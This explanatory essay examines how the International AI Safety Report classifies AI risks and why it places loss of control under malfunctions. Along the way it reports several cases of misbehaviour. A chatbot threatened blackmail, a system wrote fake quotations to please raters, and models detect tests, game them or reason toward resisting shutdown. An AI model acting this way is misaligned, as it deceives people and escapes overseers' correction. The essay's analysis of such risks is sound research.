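# How the International AI Safety Report classifies risk, and why loss of control is listed as a malfunction

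## The report and its three categories of risk

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the science on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they carry, and how developers and governments can manage those risks. It began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the European Union and 29 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to support it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a short statement from the second day of the summit, required the report to summarise the best existing research rather than produce new material, to identify priorities for further research, and to make no policy or regulatory recommendations. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the work. Independent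 researchers write the text under Bengio, who has the final say, and a panel of government nominees comments on drafts.

The report has had three editions. The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 before a summit in Seoul, with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025 before a summit in Paris, with contributions from 96 experts. The third, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 before a summit in India, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It focuses more narrowly on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. All three editions group risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and list loss of control under malfunctions.

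### General-purpose AI and risk

The Bletchley statement used the term "frontier AI". The International AI Safety Report has generally used "general-purpose AI" since its interim edition, and its 2025 glossary defines frontier AI as a particularly capable kind of general-purpose AI. A model is general-purpose if it can perform, or developers can adapt it to perform, a wide variety of tasks. A system is general-purpose if it runs on such a model. The model is the mathematical core, and the system is the product built around it. For example, GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app is a system.

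The report counts an AI system as general-purpose if it can be used for a variety of tasks. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, qualifies because researchers can apply it to many different problems within structural biology. A chess program is "narrow AI", which falls outside the report's scope, although the report draws on evidence about narrow systems where it helps. General-purpose AI also differs from "artificial general intelligence", a name for possible future systems that would equal or surpass people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Products already on sale meet the report's definition of general-purpose AI. The 2025 edition also covers future systems that might be more capable than today's, so the same chapter can discuss both ordinary chatbots and systems that nobody has built yet.

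The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Chatbots often invent facts, but the harm is usually minor. Loss of control is hypothetical and its probability is disputed, but it can still count as a serious risk because the harm might be very large. The definition doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity, and it doesn't cover causes. The categories sort risks by how they arise, since two risks of the same size may arise in entirely different ways.

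### What the categories mean

The 2025 glossary defines malicious use as employing AI to cause harm intentionally. For example, a fraudster might clone the voice of a woman's son, then call her and beg for money. The 2025 edition covers fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. In each case a person wants the harm and the AI helps to cause it. The AI itself may be working perfectly, as it is when the cloned voice fools the mother.

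The 2025 edition describes malfunctions in two slightly different ways, one starting from the user and the other from the system. In the executive summary, Bengio and the other writers write that serious risks can arise from AI malfunctions even when users have no intention to cause harm. In the glossary, they define malfunctioning as the failure of a general-purpose AI system to operate as its developer or user intended, resulting in incorrect or harmful outputs or operational disruptions.

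An everyday example of a malfunction is a chatbot giving false information to someone who asks for medical or legal advice. In a real case described in the interim edition, some lawyers used GPT-4 in their practice because they were confident in OpenAI's report that it had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The model gave them inaccurate citations, among other errors, and they faced severe professional consequences. The harm was unintended, but it arose partly because people took an exam score for a measure of professional competence. The interim edition treats such misunderstandings as central to this kind of failure, so "malfunction" in the report covers more than broken machines. Until 2025 it also included bias, for instance in a recruitment tool that marks down older applicants because most of the CVs in its training data came from younger ones, even though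 such a tool may be reproducing its data faithfully.

The two descriptions differ when the developer and the user want different things. For example, a chatbot that refuses a request because its developer trained it to do so is working as the developer intended but failing the user. The glossary's phrase "developer or user" leaves it unclear whether this is a malfunction.

Systemic risks come from the spread of the technology. The 2025 glossary defines them as broader societal risks associated with the development and deployment of general-purpose AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models or systems. In a footnote to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define them as risks that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. For example, one client replacing a freelance translator with a chatbot has little effect, but when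 many clients do so, translators lose work, even though no chatbot has made a mistake and no user has meant any harm. The 2026 edition cites research that found demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release.

The report uses "systemic risk" for risks beyond what single models can do, whereas the EU AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A reader who assumes the Act's meaning may well look for loss of control under systemic risks, but the report lists it as a malfunction.

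### Two different tests

The three definitions use more than one criterion. The user's intention separates malicious use from malfunctions. Systemic risks are distinguished by the scale of the harm and its route through a whole economy or society, regardless of the user's intention. One way to combine the definitions, reconstructed from their wording, is to ask first whether the harm comes from adoption across society, which makes the risk systemic, or from what a particular system does. In the second case, the risk is malicious use if the user meant harm and a malfunction if not.

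Because the categories have different tests, a risk can fit more than one. The 2025 edition describes a bug in an AI system that organisations across finance or healthcare all rely on, which could make them fail at the same time. The bug is a malfunction under the glossary's definition, but the report lists the case under systemic risks because the damage would be so wide only if many organisations depended on the same few systems.

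The 2025 edition lists privacy among the systemic risks, but some privacy harms also fit the other two categories. If we classify by intention, it is a malfunction when a model accidentally leaks personal details from its training data, and malicious use when someone uses AI to infer sensitive facts about particular people in order to harm them. So a risk's place in one category is only weak evidence that it lacks the features of the others, and this is as true of loss of control as of privacy.

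### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Under the 2025 definition, the relevant intentions may be those of developers, operators, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot threatened a philosophy professor with blackmail and exposure, a use of its language ability that no one had intended. The term does not imply that the system is conscious or bears anyone ill will.

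Misalignment is possible because developers train a modern AI model on data and feedback rather than writing it line by line, and what it learns may differ from what they intended. Sometimes the feedback is a poor measure of the goal, which researchers call goal misspecification. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes a study in which people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, often with fake quotations that the raters believed were real.

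In other cases the feedback is sound, but the system draws the wrong lesson from it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, they rewarded an AI agent for picking up a coin in a video game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That agent was a narrow system, and the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 found little evidence that misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

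The 2025 edition defines loss of control as a scenario in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and there is no clear way to regain control. "Control" means the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways. Most of the discussion concerns systems that actively undermine control, by hiding what they are doing or by making themselves hard to shut down, but the edition also allows for cases in which people stop supervising a system or deliberately let it run without control.

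A system would need certain capabilities to undermine control. The 2025 edition lists ten that researchers have proposed, including deception, offensive hacking and the ability to maintain copies of itself. Experts do not know what combination would be enough, and the answer would depend on the safeguards around the system and the tools it could use.

The system would also have to use those capabilities against the people in charge of it, either because someone had told it to or because it was misaligned. The usual argument for expecting this of a misaligned system is that most goals are harder to reach when an overseer might interfere. For example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. In some mathematical models, most of the goals that a sufficiently capable, goal-pursuing system might pick up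 in training would favour resisting control. The interim edition cautions that most of this work assumes a goal chosen at random, whereas developers can substantially influence the goals of a real system.

According to the 2025 edition, some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see it as a modest-likelihood risk that deserves attention because of its severity. Some give credence to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic, however. The interim edition gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems still lacked the capabilities to pose the risk but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They added that models had become more likely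 to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities might go unnoticed before release.

In the 2025 edition, the section on reliability, which covers false medical and legal answers, begins twelve pages before the section on loss of control. The executive summary groups them together as "risks from malfunctions ranging from bias and factual inaccuracy to loss of control". Neither the lawyer with the false citation nor the developer of a misaligned system wanted what happened. But a chatbot gives a false answer because it is not good enough at its task, while a system that escaped control in the way most researchers discuss would have to be very good at many tasks, including evading the people trying to stop it. Greater capability should make at least some false answers rarer, but loss of control requires it. Why, then, does the report classify both as malfunctions, and does loss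 of control belong in that category?

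## Who set the scheme, and what came before it

Bengio had the final say over the International AI Safety Report, including how it classified risks. Under the rules, neither the governments nor their nominees on the panel had a vote on the categories.

Under the report's rules, the placement of loss of control under malfunctions was an editorial decision that a group of researchers made in a few months. It was not a position negotiated by some 30 governments, which might have had a diplomatic reason behind it. Two accounts can give the impression that governments shared in the writing. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, a February 2024 press release introducing the Expert Advisory Panel, quotes Bengio as saying that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement, would "all have a hand in its writing". Two years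 later, *International AI Safety Report published*, by the law firm Wiggin, described the 2026 edition as the work of the panel, led by Bengio.

### The Chair's authority

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) is a short document that sets out the principles and procedures for the International AI Safety Report. It gives the Chair final authority over the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the final wording. The Chair also appoints senior advisers to support the writers. The panel advises the Chair. It should meet at least twice during work on each report, with the Chair presiding, to give feedback on drafts.

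A secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute ran the process. Its staff collected the panel's comments, coordinated the resulting edits, and advised Bengio on whom to appoint and how to make the report suitable for policymakers. The procedures gave these British officials no power to overrule him as Chair.

When panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides. The panel then receives a near-final version, and any member who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. A government's nominee could therefore object to the categories in print but could not block them.

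*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a different arrangement for a separate United Nations panel. An advisory council could amend the wording of a report by a two-thirds vote, and it would approve the final text by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if not. Under rules like these, a large enough majority could have moved loss of control to another category against the Chair's wishes.

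Bengio's authority doesn't show that he devised the categories himself. According to both the interim and 2025 editions, the experts writing the report, under the Chair's leadership, "collectively had full discretion over its content". This account is consistent with the procedures if Bengio left many decisions to the writers. Sören Mindermann (the scientific lead of both editions), Daniel Privitera (their lead writer) or anyone else in the writing group may have proposed the scheme. Both editions also carry a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the Chair or any other individual contributor, so it would be a mistake to treat the placement as Bengio's personal theory of loss of control.

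The UK government's page for the 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), claims that neither industry nor government influenced the content. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the UK chose the Chair and supplied the secretariat, and government nominees commented on the drafts. It is more defensible to say that no government could dictate the text. According to the same page, the Chair and the panel had agreed on the procedures, so the nominees had accepted that their role was advisory.

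### The panel's influence and its printed dissent

In his foreword to the interim edition, Bengio thanks the panel's members for early comments that shaped the report's scope and for later feedback on the full draft. The main decision about scope in that edition was to cover only general-purpose AI, which was compatible with almost any set of risk categories. The panel may have discussed the categories at the same meetings, but Bengio does not mention it in the foreword.

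The interim edition has an appendix called "Differing views" with two notes, both by Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. In one, he objected that the report's tone was too negative. He feared that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and that the report would therefore influence them less.

In the other note, Seoighe asks the writers to assess, in future editions, what generative AI does to education, democratic processes and the supply of public information, and to cover regulation as well as technical remedies. He also wants them to discuss human rights assessments that take place before anyone develops or deploys a system, and calls their absence a significant omission. Neither note concerns the three categories or the placement of loss of control.

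None of the panel's 32 members, including Seoighe, had an objection to the classification printed. This is evidence that it was not a major point of contention among the governments' nominees, but much weaker evidence that they approved of it. A member might have raised the matter in a meeting and accepted Bengio's answer, or thought it too minor for a formal note when experts could not agree on whether loss of control was plausible at all. Some may also have been reluctant to dissent publicly from a joint international project. Only panel members were offered the chance to record an objection, so the appendix would not show whether a writer or senior adviser disliked the placement.

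The tables of contents of the 2025 and 2026 editions have no section on differing views, but this does not by itself show that everyone agreed. The contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major", and the procedures allowed members to record dissent in footnotes.

The procedures applied only to the interim and 2025 editions, and the government intended to review them before any further report. It does not seem to have published a new version. By October 2025, the only update to its web notice about the panel advising Bengio was a new list of members. The 2026 edition may have followed the old procedures, or Bengio and the panel may have settled on new ones without announcing them.

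Later publications describe the panel's role more narrowly than Bengio's first foreword did. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), a shorter publication released between full editions, says the panel provided "technical feedback only", and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations then reviewed a consolidated draft, and the writers and the Chair incorporated the comments "where appropriate". On this account, a nominee of the Chinese or French government had the same formal standing as a reviewer from a think tank.

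The panel's membership also changed. In July 2025 the official list of those advising Bengio still included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. The countries that Bengio and colleagues list in February 2026 do not include the United States, and they do not explain why. The three categories remained. Governments had never needed to approve them, so the absence of the United States had no formal effect on them.

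### Loss of control before the interim edition

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* sorted the same risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It had no heading for malfunctions.

The paper describes two routes to loss of control. In one, people hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or more effective than a human. The economy comes to depend on these systems, and taking control back becomes costly or dangerous, even if no developer wanted this. In the other, AI systems act to reduce human control. A system would need both the disposition to do this and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition might come from goals its developers never intended, or from someone who deliberately gave it the goal of reducing human control, such as a terrorist or a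 person who regards advanced AI as humanity's natural successor.

These causes have little in common except their outcome. A heading named after that outcome can cover all of them, but "malfunctions" fits the unintended goals much better than it fits the terrorist.

Loss of control also had its own roundtable at the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the roundtables of 1 November, four of which dealt with types of risk: misuse, unpredictable advances in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the one on loss of control. Its participants considered current systems fairly easy to control, because the systems needed human prompting, planned badly and could do little in the physical world. They also thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat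 from future systems that were "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". The summary of another roundtable, on national policy, lists misuse, loss of control and wider societal harms, which were the headings of the October paper.

Six months later, the interim edition arranged the risks as follows.

| Risk | October 2023 paper | Interim edition, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Its own heading | Malfunctions |
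| Bias | Societal harms | Malfunctions |
| False or unreliable answers | Mainly under the limitations of current AI | Malfunctions |
| Job losses | Societal harms | Systemic risks |
| Market concentration | Cross-cutting risk factors | Systemic risks |
| Cyberattacks | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Misuse | Malicious use |

The misuse category stayed almost the same. Most of the change came from the new malfunctions category, which combines material from three parts of the earlier paper.

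They almost certainly consulted that paper while writing. Both introductions open with the same sentence about being "in the midst of a technological revolution", followed by a nearly identical one about what AI promises to transform. Both documents also have a section on "cross-cutting risk factors", meaning conditions such as competitive pressure that contribute to several risks.

Many of the same people were also involved. Eight experts had commented on the October paper, although the UK government noted that it did not represent their views. Four of them went on to work on the interim edition: Bengio as Chair, and Paul Christiano, Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid as senior advisers. Three of the roundtable chairs also contributed. Yi Zeng, who had led the discussion of unpredictable advances, joined the panel as China's nominee, and Angela McLean, who had led one on the role of scientists,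 joined as the UK's. Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the table on AI in society, became a senior adviser. Bengio and at least some of his colleagues therefore already knew of a scheme in which loss of control stood alone when the interim edition departed from it.

A possible clue appears at the end of the October paper's discussion of bias, where the UK government remarked that discrimination by a model could be seen as "a kind of alignment problem", because the system was behaving in ways its developers had not intended. The same is true of a system that resists control in pursuit of an unintended goal. That reasoning might well lead someone to move bias out of societal harms and put it beside loss of control, under a heading for unintended behaviour like the one in the interim edition. But this link is inferred from the two texts, and the category may have another origin.

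### Misuse, accidents and structure

The report's three categories resemble an older division in academic work on AI risk. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the legal and security website Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that researchers commonly divided the risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that this left out structural harms, which arise from the incentives and pressures under which people develop and use AI. Misuse, accidents and structural harms roughly match malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, though some pairs match more closely than others.

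Misuse, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe define it, is broader than the report's category of malicious use. They define it as using AI unethically, with malice as the clearest case, while the report's category requires an intention to cause harm. A company that secretly uses AI to monitor its employees' moods may be acting unethically even if its managers wish nobody any harm, so this could count as misuse without being malicious use.

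The categories of accidents and malfunctions are very close. In their 2019 article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe define accident risks as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. The same crash would count as a malfunction under the 2025 glossary's definition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not discuss loss of control, but a misaligned system that escaped its developers would meet their definition of an accident because it would be behaving in an unintended way.

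"Malfunction" describes how a system behaved without implying whose fault it was, whereas "accident" can suggest that nobody was to blame. In a discussion under the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter suggested that a catastrophe due to negligence would fall somewhere between an accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

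Structural risk is the hardest to match. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the term for harm that can occur even if a technology works as intended and nobody misuses it. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one prominent interpretation helped bring about the war. AI might have a similar effect if it let states track one another's nuclear submarines and missiles. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

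Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention job losses, monopolies and the erosion of privacy, all of which have counterparts among the interim edition's systemic risks. But they are equally interested in how existing pressures affect AI, and their example is a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for the car to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The interim edition lists this kind of competitive pressure under cross-cutting risk factors, so the 2019 idea of structure corresponds to two separate parts of the later scheme.

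Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented structure as a perspective to use alongside accident and misuse, so the Uber crash could be an accident and still have structural causes. A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, makes this overlap explicit and warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The interim edition, by contrast, gives each risk one main entry in its table of contents. For example, a company under competitive pressure might release a misaligned system and lose control of it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could analyse that event both as an accident and as a product of the company's incentives. In the interim edition, the event belongs under malfunctions, and the incentives are discussed in another section.

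The resemblance makes some influence plausible but doesn't prove it. The division between misuse and accidents was already common in 2019, so the report's writers could have taken it from many places, and they could have thought of adding a category for wider social effects themselves. Dafoe is listed as an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, but the categories were almost two years old by then.

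### The missing explanation

The principles of February 2024 required the report's writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagreed. In the executive summary of the interim edition, they did this for how likely loss of control is, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent. They introduced the three categories in a single sentence, without explaining the choice or mentioning alternatives. They did the same in the executive summary of the 2025 edition.

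In a note at the end of the interim edition, Bengio writes that the short time available had forced "several difficult procedural decisions" and decisions about scope. He defends the restriction to general-purpose AI and lists what he hopes to improve, including the synthesis of evidence, the range of people consulted, and the coverage of global inequality and the environment. He does not defend the three risk categories or suggest reconsidering them. Mindermann and Privitera, who could probably explain the categories as well as Bengio could, stayed on as his advisers while he planned the 2026 edition, which kept all three.

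## What changed between the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions

The 2024 interim edition and the 2025 edition each had 13 risk sections, divided among malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The 2026 edition has eight, under the same three headings. The table lists the section titles in all three editions, with sections on the same subject in the same row.

| Category | Interim edition, May 2024 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
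|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
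| Malfunctions | Risks from product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Risks from bias and underrepresentation | Bias | No section |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | No section |
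| Systemic risks | Market concentration risks and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | Risks to the environment | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | Risks to privacy | No section |
| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | Risks of copyright infringement | No section |
| Systemic risks | No section | No section | Risks to human autonomy |

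The section on systemic risks shrank the most, from 39 pages in 2025 to 12 in 2026, while the section on malicious use stayed at 26. The malfunctions section went from 22 pages to 13, and its part on loss of control went from 10 to 8. Loss of control therefore takes up about three-fifths of the malfunctions section in 2026, up from a little under half in 2025.

The four sections on malicious use kept their subjects, but one now extends beyond malicious use. "Influence and manipulation" also covers AI companion apps that developers optimised to keep users engaged and that can leave some users psychologically dependent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of these harms are unintentional and keep the section's main focus on deliberate manipulation.

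The meaning of "malfunction" also shifted slightly. The 2025 glossary refers to what the developer or user intended, whereas in the 2026 risk chapter malfunctions are cases where AI systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". The new wording avoids the question of whose intention counts, but behaviour can be unintended without being unexpected. For example, evaluators now expect some models to look for loopholes in tests and design the tests to catch this, even though nobody intends the models to do it.

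In the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues caution that the categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". They present the categories as a structured way to analyse different mechanisms of harm, which is a reason for having categories but doesn't explain why they chose these three or why they put any particular risk where they did.

### Malfunctions without bias

The first section under malfunctions has had a different name in each edition. In 2024 it was called "Product functionality issues", which suggests a product that cannot do the job people use it for, like the chatbot that gave lawyers false citations. The 2026 edition still covers such errors, and cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. But much of the section now concerns AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals by taking actions, such as running code or sending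 messages, with little human oversight.

Bengio and colleagues list five kinds of reliability failure. Any AI system may invent facts, make basic reasoning errors or fail on unfamiliar inputs. Agents can also misuse their tools, as when one exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside service. Groups of agents can fail to coordinate or come into conflict, and one agent's error may spread to the others. An agent's mistake may do damage before anyone sees it, unlike an error in a chatbot's citation, which a lawyer has a chance to catch before filing.

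This brings the section closer to loss of control, which also concerns systems that act without a person checking each step. The 2026 edition also defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended, so a reliability failure is almost exactly what the 2025 glossary called a malfunction. Taken literally, this definition would make most loss-of-control scenarios extreme reliability failures. The International AI Safety Report nevertheless separates the two because loss of control would require much greater capabilities, used in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight.

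The report dropped its two sections on bias one at a time. The 2024 interim edition had a section on the risk, called "bias and underrepresentation", and another on technical approaches to fairness and representation. The 2025 edition no longer had a section on fairness methods, but its section on the risk was eight pages long, twice the length of the one on reliability. The 2026 edition has no section on either subject.

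The remaining material on bias is scattered. Bengio and colleagues give inaccurate and biased medical information as an example of hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. In the section on human autonomy, they cite a study in which chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions. In the chapter on capabilities, they still address underrepresentation, noting that models perform worse in languages less common in their training data. They discuss "automation bias" at more length, but this is a bias in people, who tend to trust a machine's output too readily. None of these passages deals with the kind of discrimination the recruitment tool would commit by marking down older applicants.

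The removal of bias matters for the placement of loss of control because bias linked it to reliability failures, the other remaining malfunction. Reliability failures usually come from too little capability, while loss of control would require a lot of it. The recruitment tool resembles both. It is an ordinary product with an ordinary fault, but it may also have learned its data very well and picked up a pattern that its developers would reject. The UK government's October 2023 remark about bias as a kind of alignment problem may have helped inspire the malfunctions category, which no longer includes bias.

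### The focus on emerging risks

The 2026 edition omits some issues that the 2025 edition covered because its scope is restricted to emerging risks. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of the omitted issues.

Bengio and colleagues concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, a focus they base partly on the Bletchley Declaration. The governments that issued the declaration singled out frontier safety risks, including misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity. They also recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Bengio and colleagues aim to complement other assessments of these broader effects, including the work of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

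The other reason is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues consider this dilemma most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest, so they concentrate on the issues that remain particularly uncertain.

Both reasons favour keeping loss of control, because the Declaration mentions control and experts disagree about this risk more than about almost any other in the 2026 edition. The reasons don't explain as well why some other risks stayed, such as fake sexual images and job losses, which are not obviously at the frontier of capabilities. Criminals can make fake sexual images with tools that are often free and need no technical skill, and the harm to victims is well documented. Job losses depend at least as much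 on how widely firms adopt AI as on what the most advanced model can do. There may be other good reasons to include both.

The footnote also leaves out two of the subjects that lost their sections, the AI divide and market concentration. They may have been removed because the report's scope narrowed generally, but Bengio and colleagues do not say so. In his foreword, Bengio writes that the change followed "extensive consultation", but he does not name the people consulted or report any objections.

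In 2024, Bengio hoped to improve the coverage of global inequality and the environment, but both had lost their sections by 2026. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, got a little of what he had asked for on human rights, because the 2026 edition's list of methods for evaluating risk includes the fundamental rights impact assessments that the EU AI Act requires.

The 2026 edition contains a small sign of the older, wider scope. In his foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister and a summit host, writes that the edition reviews the "concentration of power" among other challenges, but the table of contents has no section on it.

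### Where the systemic risks went

Bengio and colleagues still mention the facts about most of the subjects that lost their sections, but for a different purpose.

Electricity use, the clearest example, now appears in the chapter on capabilities as something that might slow AI development. Bengio and colleagues cite a projection that AI computation worldwide would need about as much electricity in 2026 as Austria or Finland. They estimate that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, enough for millions of American homes, and conclude that energy shortages will probably not stop developers from scaling up before the end of the decade. Their discussion is about whether AI will have enough power, whereas a section on environmental risk would cover how generating that power affects the environment.

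The 2026 edition mentions copyright when discussing secrecy about training data. Developers rarely disclose much about this data, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. The edition mentions privacy in several places, including under malfunctions, where it gives an agent that exposed a user's private image as an example of a tool-use failure. The interim and 2025 editions classed privacy as a whole as a systemic risk, so the same leak would have come under that heading.

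The AI divide is still partly covered in the section on labour markets. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI tools, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies. They also cite an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to economic growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Elsewhere they note that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, too much for independent researchers to replicate one and check the developer's claims.

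The 2025 edition covered market concentration in the same section as "single points of failure", meaning models that so many organisations rely on that one fault could disrupt them all. The 2026 edition moves single points of failure to the chapter on risk management. It adds that relying on several developers may help less than it seems, because separately developed models can process information in similar ways and share weaknesses. Its section on malfunctions covers a related possibility, that agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way. A shared bug, which the 2025 edition listed as a systemic risk, could therefore fall under either risk management or malfunctions in 2026.

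The only new section on systemic risks, on human autonomy, covers how AI affects people's ability to think and decide for themselves. It also includes part of what was previously covered under loss of control.

### Risk factors and open-weight models

The interim edition's risk chapter also had a section outside the three categories. It followed the section on systemic risks and covered cross-cutting risk factors, such as competitive pressure, which it divided into technical and societal factors.

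The 2025 edition had no such section in its risk chapter. Its chapter on risk management instead had a section called "General challenges for risk management and policymaking", again divided into technical and societal parts. In the 2026 edition, this section became "Technical and institutional challenges", with ten challenges in four groups: gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers have and outsiders lack, market failures, and the difficulty of designing and coordinating institutions.

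The International AI Safety Report now lists competitive pressure among the market failures. Bengio and colleagues explain that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Governments face similar pressure if they believe other countries are putting speed first. Both may underinvest in safety because much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

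The move turned these conditions from risk factors, which help cause harm, into challenges for risk management, which make harm harder to prevent. Competitive pressure can do both. In the interim edition, the general discussion of companies' incentives was in the same chapter as loss of control. Since 2025 it has been in the next chapter, so a reader who looks only at the risks may think loss of control is mainly about the properties of the system. The 2026 section on loss of control partly corrects this. It lists economic incentives and strategic pressure among the reasons people might deploy AI in sensitive places with too few safeguards, and it refers readers to the discussion of competition.

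The report's treatment of open-weight models changed in a similar way. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, and run or modify it without the developer's permission. The interim edition had no section on these models. The 2025 edition had one at the end of the risk chapter, outside the three categories, and Bengio mentioned it in his foreword as an example of an additional topic. Openness would have been hard to put into one category because it affects both malicious use and other risks, and also has considerable benefits for research.

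The 2026 edition covers open-weight models under risk management, and stresses that developers cannot recall them and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. The *Second Key Update*, which the UK government published three months earlier, in November 2025, had already treated them this way, in a discussion of how developers train models to be safe. One training technique tries to make a model "unlearn" harmful knowledge, but other people can reverse it by training the model on fewer than 100 examples.

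### The Key Updates of 2025

The *Second Key Update* was one of two short updates published between the 2025 and 2026 editions because AI seemed to be changing too fast for a yearly report. Neither update uses all three risk categories.

The UK government published the first Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk, in October 2025. Its five risk sections cover biological risk, cyber offence and defence, AI companions, labour markets, and "monitoring and controllability". The update covers these areas because there was substantial new evidence on them. It gives each its own heading, rather than grouping biological and cyber risks under malicious use or classifying labour market effects as systemic.

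The update discusses loss of control under monitoring and controllability. Some models can detect that they are being tested and then behave differently, which makes it harder to predict what they will do after release. The update says this could raise the risk of "users, AI companies, or other actors losing control" of deployed systems. This description is broader than the definition in the 2025 edition, where loss of control means that nobody has control. For example, if a company lost control of an agent running on rented computers but the owner of the computers could still switch it off, that would fit the update's description but not the 2025 definition.

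The second update organises its technical material by whether a safeguard applies during training, when a model becomes part of a product, or after release. It lists two goals for technical safeguards: preventing misuse, and preventing malfunctions or limiting the damage. Its example of a malfunction is a factually incorrect answer. It also mentions research on keeping human control over increasingly autonomous systems, but does not assign this research to either goal.

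Systemic risk is missing from these goals, probably because of the update's subject. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, or build a filter for false answers, but no filter will prevent job losses across a whole profession. The update mentions society's ability to resist and recover from harm as a last layer of defence, but leaves the details to the 2026 edition.

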